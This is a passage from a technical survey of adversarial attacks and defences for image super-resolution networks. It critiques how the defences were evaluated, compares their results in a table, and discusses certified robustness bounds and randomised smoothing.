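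Yue and colleagues also tested four existing defences on CDC: JPEG compression, random resizing, a fixed high-frequency filter and a feature-denoising method. At 8/255, their own defence beat the best of these by 1.05 dB.

### Was the attack computed through the whole defence?

Yue and colleagues describe their attack as white-box but do not report averaging its gradients over different random filters. If each step used a single random draw, the gradient signs would have been unstable, and ten small steps may have been too few to overcome this. Averaging over twenty draws at each step would need only 200 gradient computations per image.

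They also do not report an attack on the classifier. Its yes-or-no decision blocks the gradient, but its underlying score does not, so an attacker could look for a perturbation that damages the output while keeping the score for "clean" high. If this worked, the filters would stay off, leaving only the adversarially trained network. The version with adversarial training alone reached 22.13 dB, which is a rough guide to the result.

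The attacker could also use frequencies that the filter never removes. For a square image, about 29 per cent of the coefficients lie below the lowest possible threshold. It is an open question whether perturbations confined to these coefficients would do much damage.

Yue and colleagues argue that the highest frequencies are the most likely to contain adversarial noise, but the printed formula for their filter keeps a coefficient above the threshold with probability r. The highest frequencies would then survive most often, and about two thirds of the coefficients above the threshold would remain. The formula may be reversed in print, which checking the code could confirm.

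### Adversarial training and sharpness

In its general form, adversarial training looks for network weights that minimise

the average over training images of max ℓ(f(X + δ), Y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here Y is the true photograph and ℓ is the training loss. An inner attack approximates the maximum, so training with a 10-step attack requires about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. The network learns to give nearly the same output for all small images within the budget, which lowers its gain.

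Keeping a network's output steady under small input changes conflicts with producing sharp, natural-looking detail. Ohayon and colleagues showed this with a network that recovers a random number from a noisy copy. They added a training penalty on the difference between f(Y) and f(Y + Z), where f is the network, Y is the noisy input and Z is a small random change. Increasing the penalty made the output steadier, but the pairs of inputs and outputs looked less like real ones.

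They also compared two face upscalers. They shrank 1,000 photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, added noise and attacked them at 16/255 so that a gender classifier would label the enlarged faces female. GFPGAN, which is designed to produce realistic faces, added features such as make-up and jewellery. A second classifier labelled 72.2 per cent of its attacked outputs female, up from 63.3 per cent without the attack. For an RRDB network trained on the same data for pixel accuracy alone, the share fell slightly, from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent.

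RRDB resisted the attack designed to add facial features, but training for pixel accuracy tends to produce blurry faces. Such training is also not a general defence, since ordinary attacks severely damage RRDB's output. The two networks have different architectures, so their training may not explain all of the difference in their results.

Castillo, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Real-World Super-Resolution through Adversarial Robustness*, tried to keep realistic texture by applying adversarial training to ESRGAN. They wanted the network to cope with camera noise and other unfamiliar corruption, and used attacks as a source of difficult training images. Starting from a trained ESRGAN, they repeated these steps:

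1. Freeze the network and add random noise to the small image, in clumps of pixels because real noise tends to span several.
2. Use PGD to increase the output's pixel and feature errors, measured against the true photograph.
3. Train the network, with its discriminator, to recover the photograph from the attacked image.

Castillo and colleagues report that this single network outperformed specialised methods on benchmarks of real-world corruption. Its validation images contain simulated or natural corruption, not adversarial perturbations, so the result is evidence of robustness to noise. A network can handle noise well and still have a few high-gain patterns that an attacker could find. Running the 2019 attack on both the original and retrained ESRGAN would be a useful test, because ESRGAN is the most fragile of the well-studied models.

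### Fine-tuning LIIF

Even a little adversarial training seems to change an upscaler. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LIIF with only 100 attacked images among thousands of clean ones, its robustness index fell by about a quarter, and its accuracy on clean images did not drop.

Without a test under attack, the benefit can only be estimated. If the damage fell in proportion to the index, the output PSNR would rise by 2.6 dB. This would bring LIIF's output under SIAGT at 8/255 from 16.6 to about 19.2 dB, which is still heavily damaged. The estimate may be too high because the index samples only points close to the clean image, and fine-tuning could flatten the slope there but leave it steep further away.

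### The defences compared

The table shows the main tests. The PSNRs under attack for CDC compare the output with the true photograph, while those for EDSR compare it with the clean output, so the gains are not directly comparable. All the clean PSNRs compare the output with the true photograph.

| Defence | Attack used | Adapted to the defence? | Result under attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
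| One-pixel resizing, EDSR | I-FGSM, 8/255 | No | 16.14 to 25.01 dB | Not reported |
| Self-ensemble, EDSR | I-FGSM, 8/255 | No | 16.14 to 23.47 dB | Not reported |
| Entropy regularisation, smaller EDSR | Feature disruptive attack, 4/255 | Yes, computed on the defended network | 31.65 to 41.03 dB | 27.54 to 27.28 dB |
| Adversarial training alone, CDC | I-FGSM, 8/255 | Yes, but only 10 steps | 18.98 to 22.13 dB | 29.33 to 29.27 dB |
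| Frequency filter, classifier and adversarial training, CDC | I-FGSM, 8/255 | No averaging over filters or attack on the classifier reported | 18.98 to 26.88 dB | 29.33 to 29.30 dB |
| Fine-tuning, LIIF | None; robustness index only | Not applicable | Index 0.1645 to 0.1225 | 27.596 to 27.603 dB |

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* describes a defence that uses an upscaler to protect a different model. The defence first smooths the attacked image to weaken the perturbation, then enlarges it with a diffusion upscaler and resizes the result for the protected model. It does not use upscalers that build directly on the original pixels, because these can carry the perturbation into the enlarged image.

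Someone who wants the enlarged image itself could use the same steps, but the smoothing removes some of the faint detail that an upscaler needs. The diffusion upscaler might have its own weaknesses. Cleaning the input also does not fix a corrupted upscaler such as AdvSR, from *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, because the attack is in the weights.

### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change the output by more than a stated amount. It would remove the need to guess whether a better attack exists. Bicubic interpolation has such a bound, 12.5 levels for a budget of 8, but none of the defences in the table does.

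Useful bounds on a deep network's gain are hard to prove. One simple method is to multiply the maximum gains of all the layers, but the result is usually far too high. If each of 30 layers had a maximum gain of 2, the bound would be about a billion, even if the network's real gain were only 20.

Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the outputs. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and output pixels lie between 0 and 255, the average at any pixel can change by at most about

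102 · d / σ,

where d is the square root of the sum of the squared input changes. For a colour image of 80 by 120 pixels in which every value changes by 8 levels, d is about 1,360. Limiting the output change to 25 levels would then require noise with a standard deviation of about 5,500 levels, more than twenty times the full brightness range. Nothing of the picture would remain for the upscaler to enlarge. Counting only the input pixels that affect a given output pixel would reduce this figure, but in a deep network they can cover much of the image.

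If an upscaler is deterministic and its outputs look natural and fit their inputs, the theorem of Ohayon and colleagues also rules out a proof that its gain is low for every input. A certified bound for a particular image could still be small, because the high-gain inputs may be rare.
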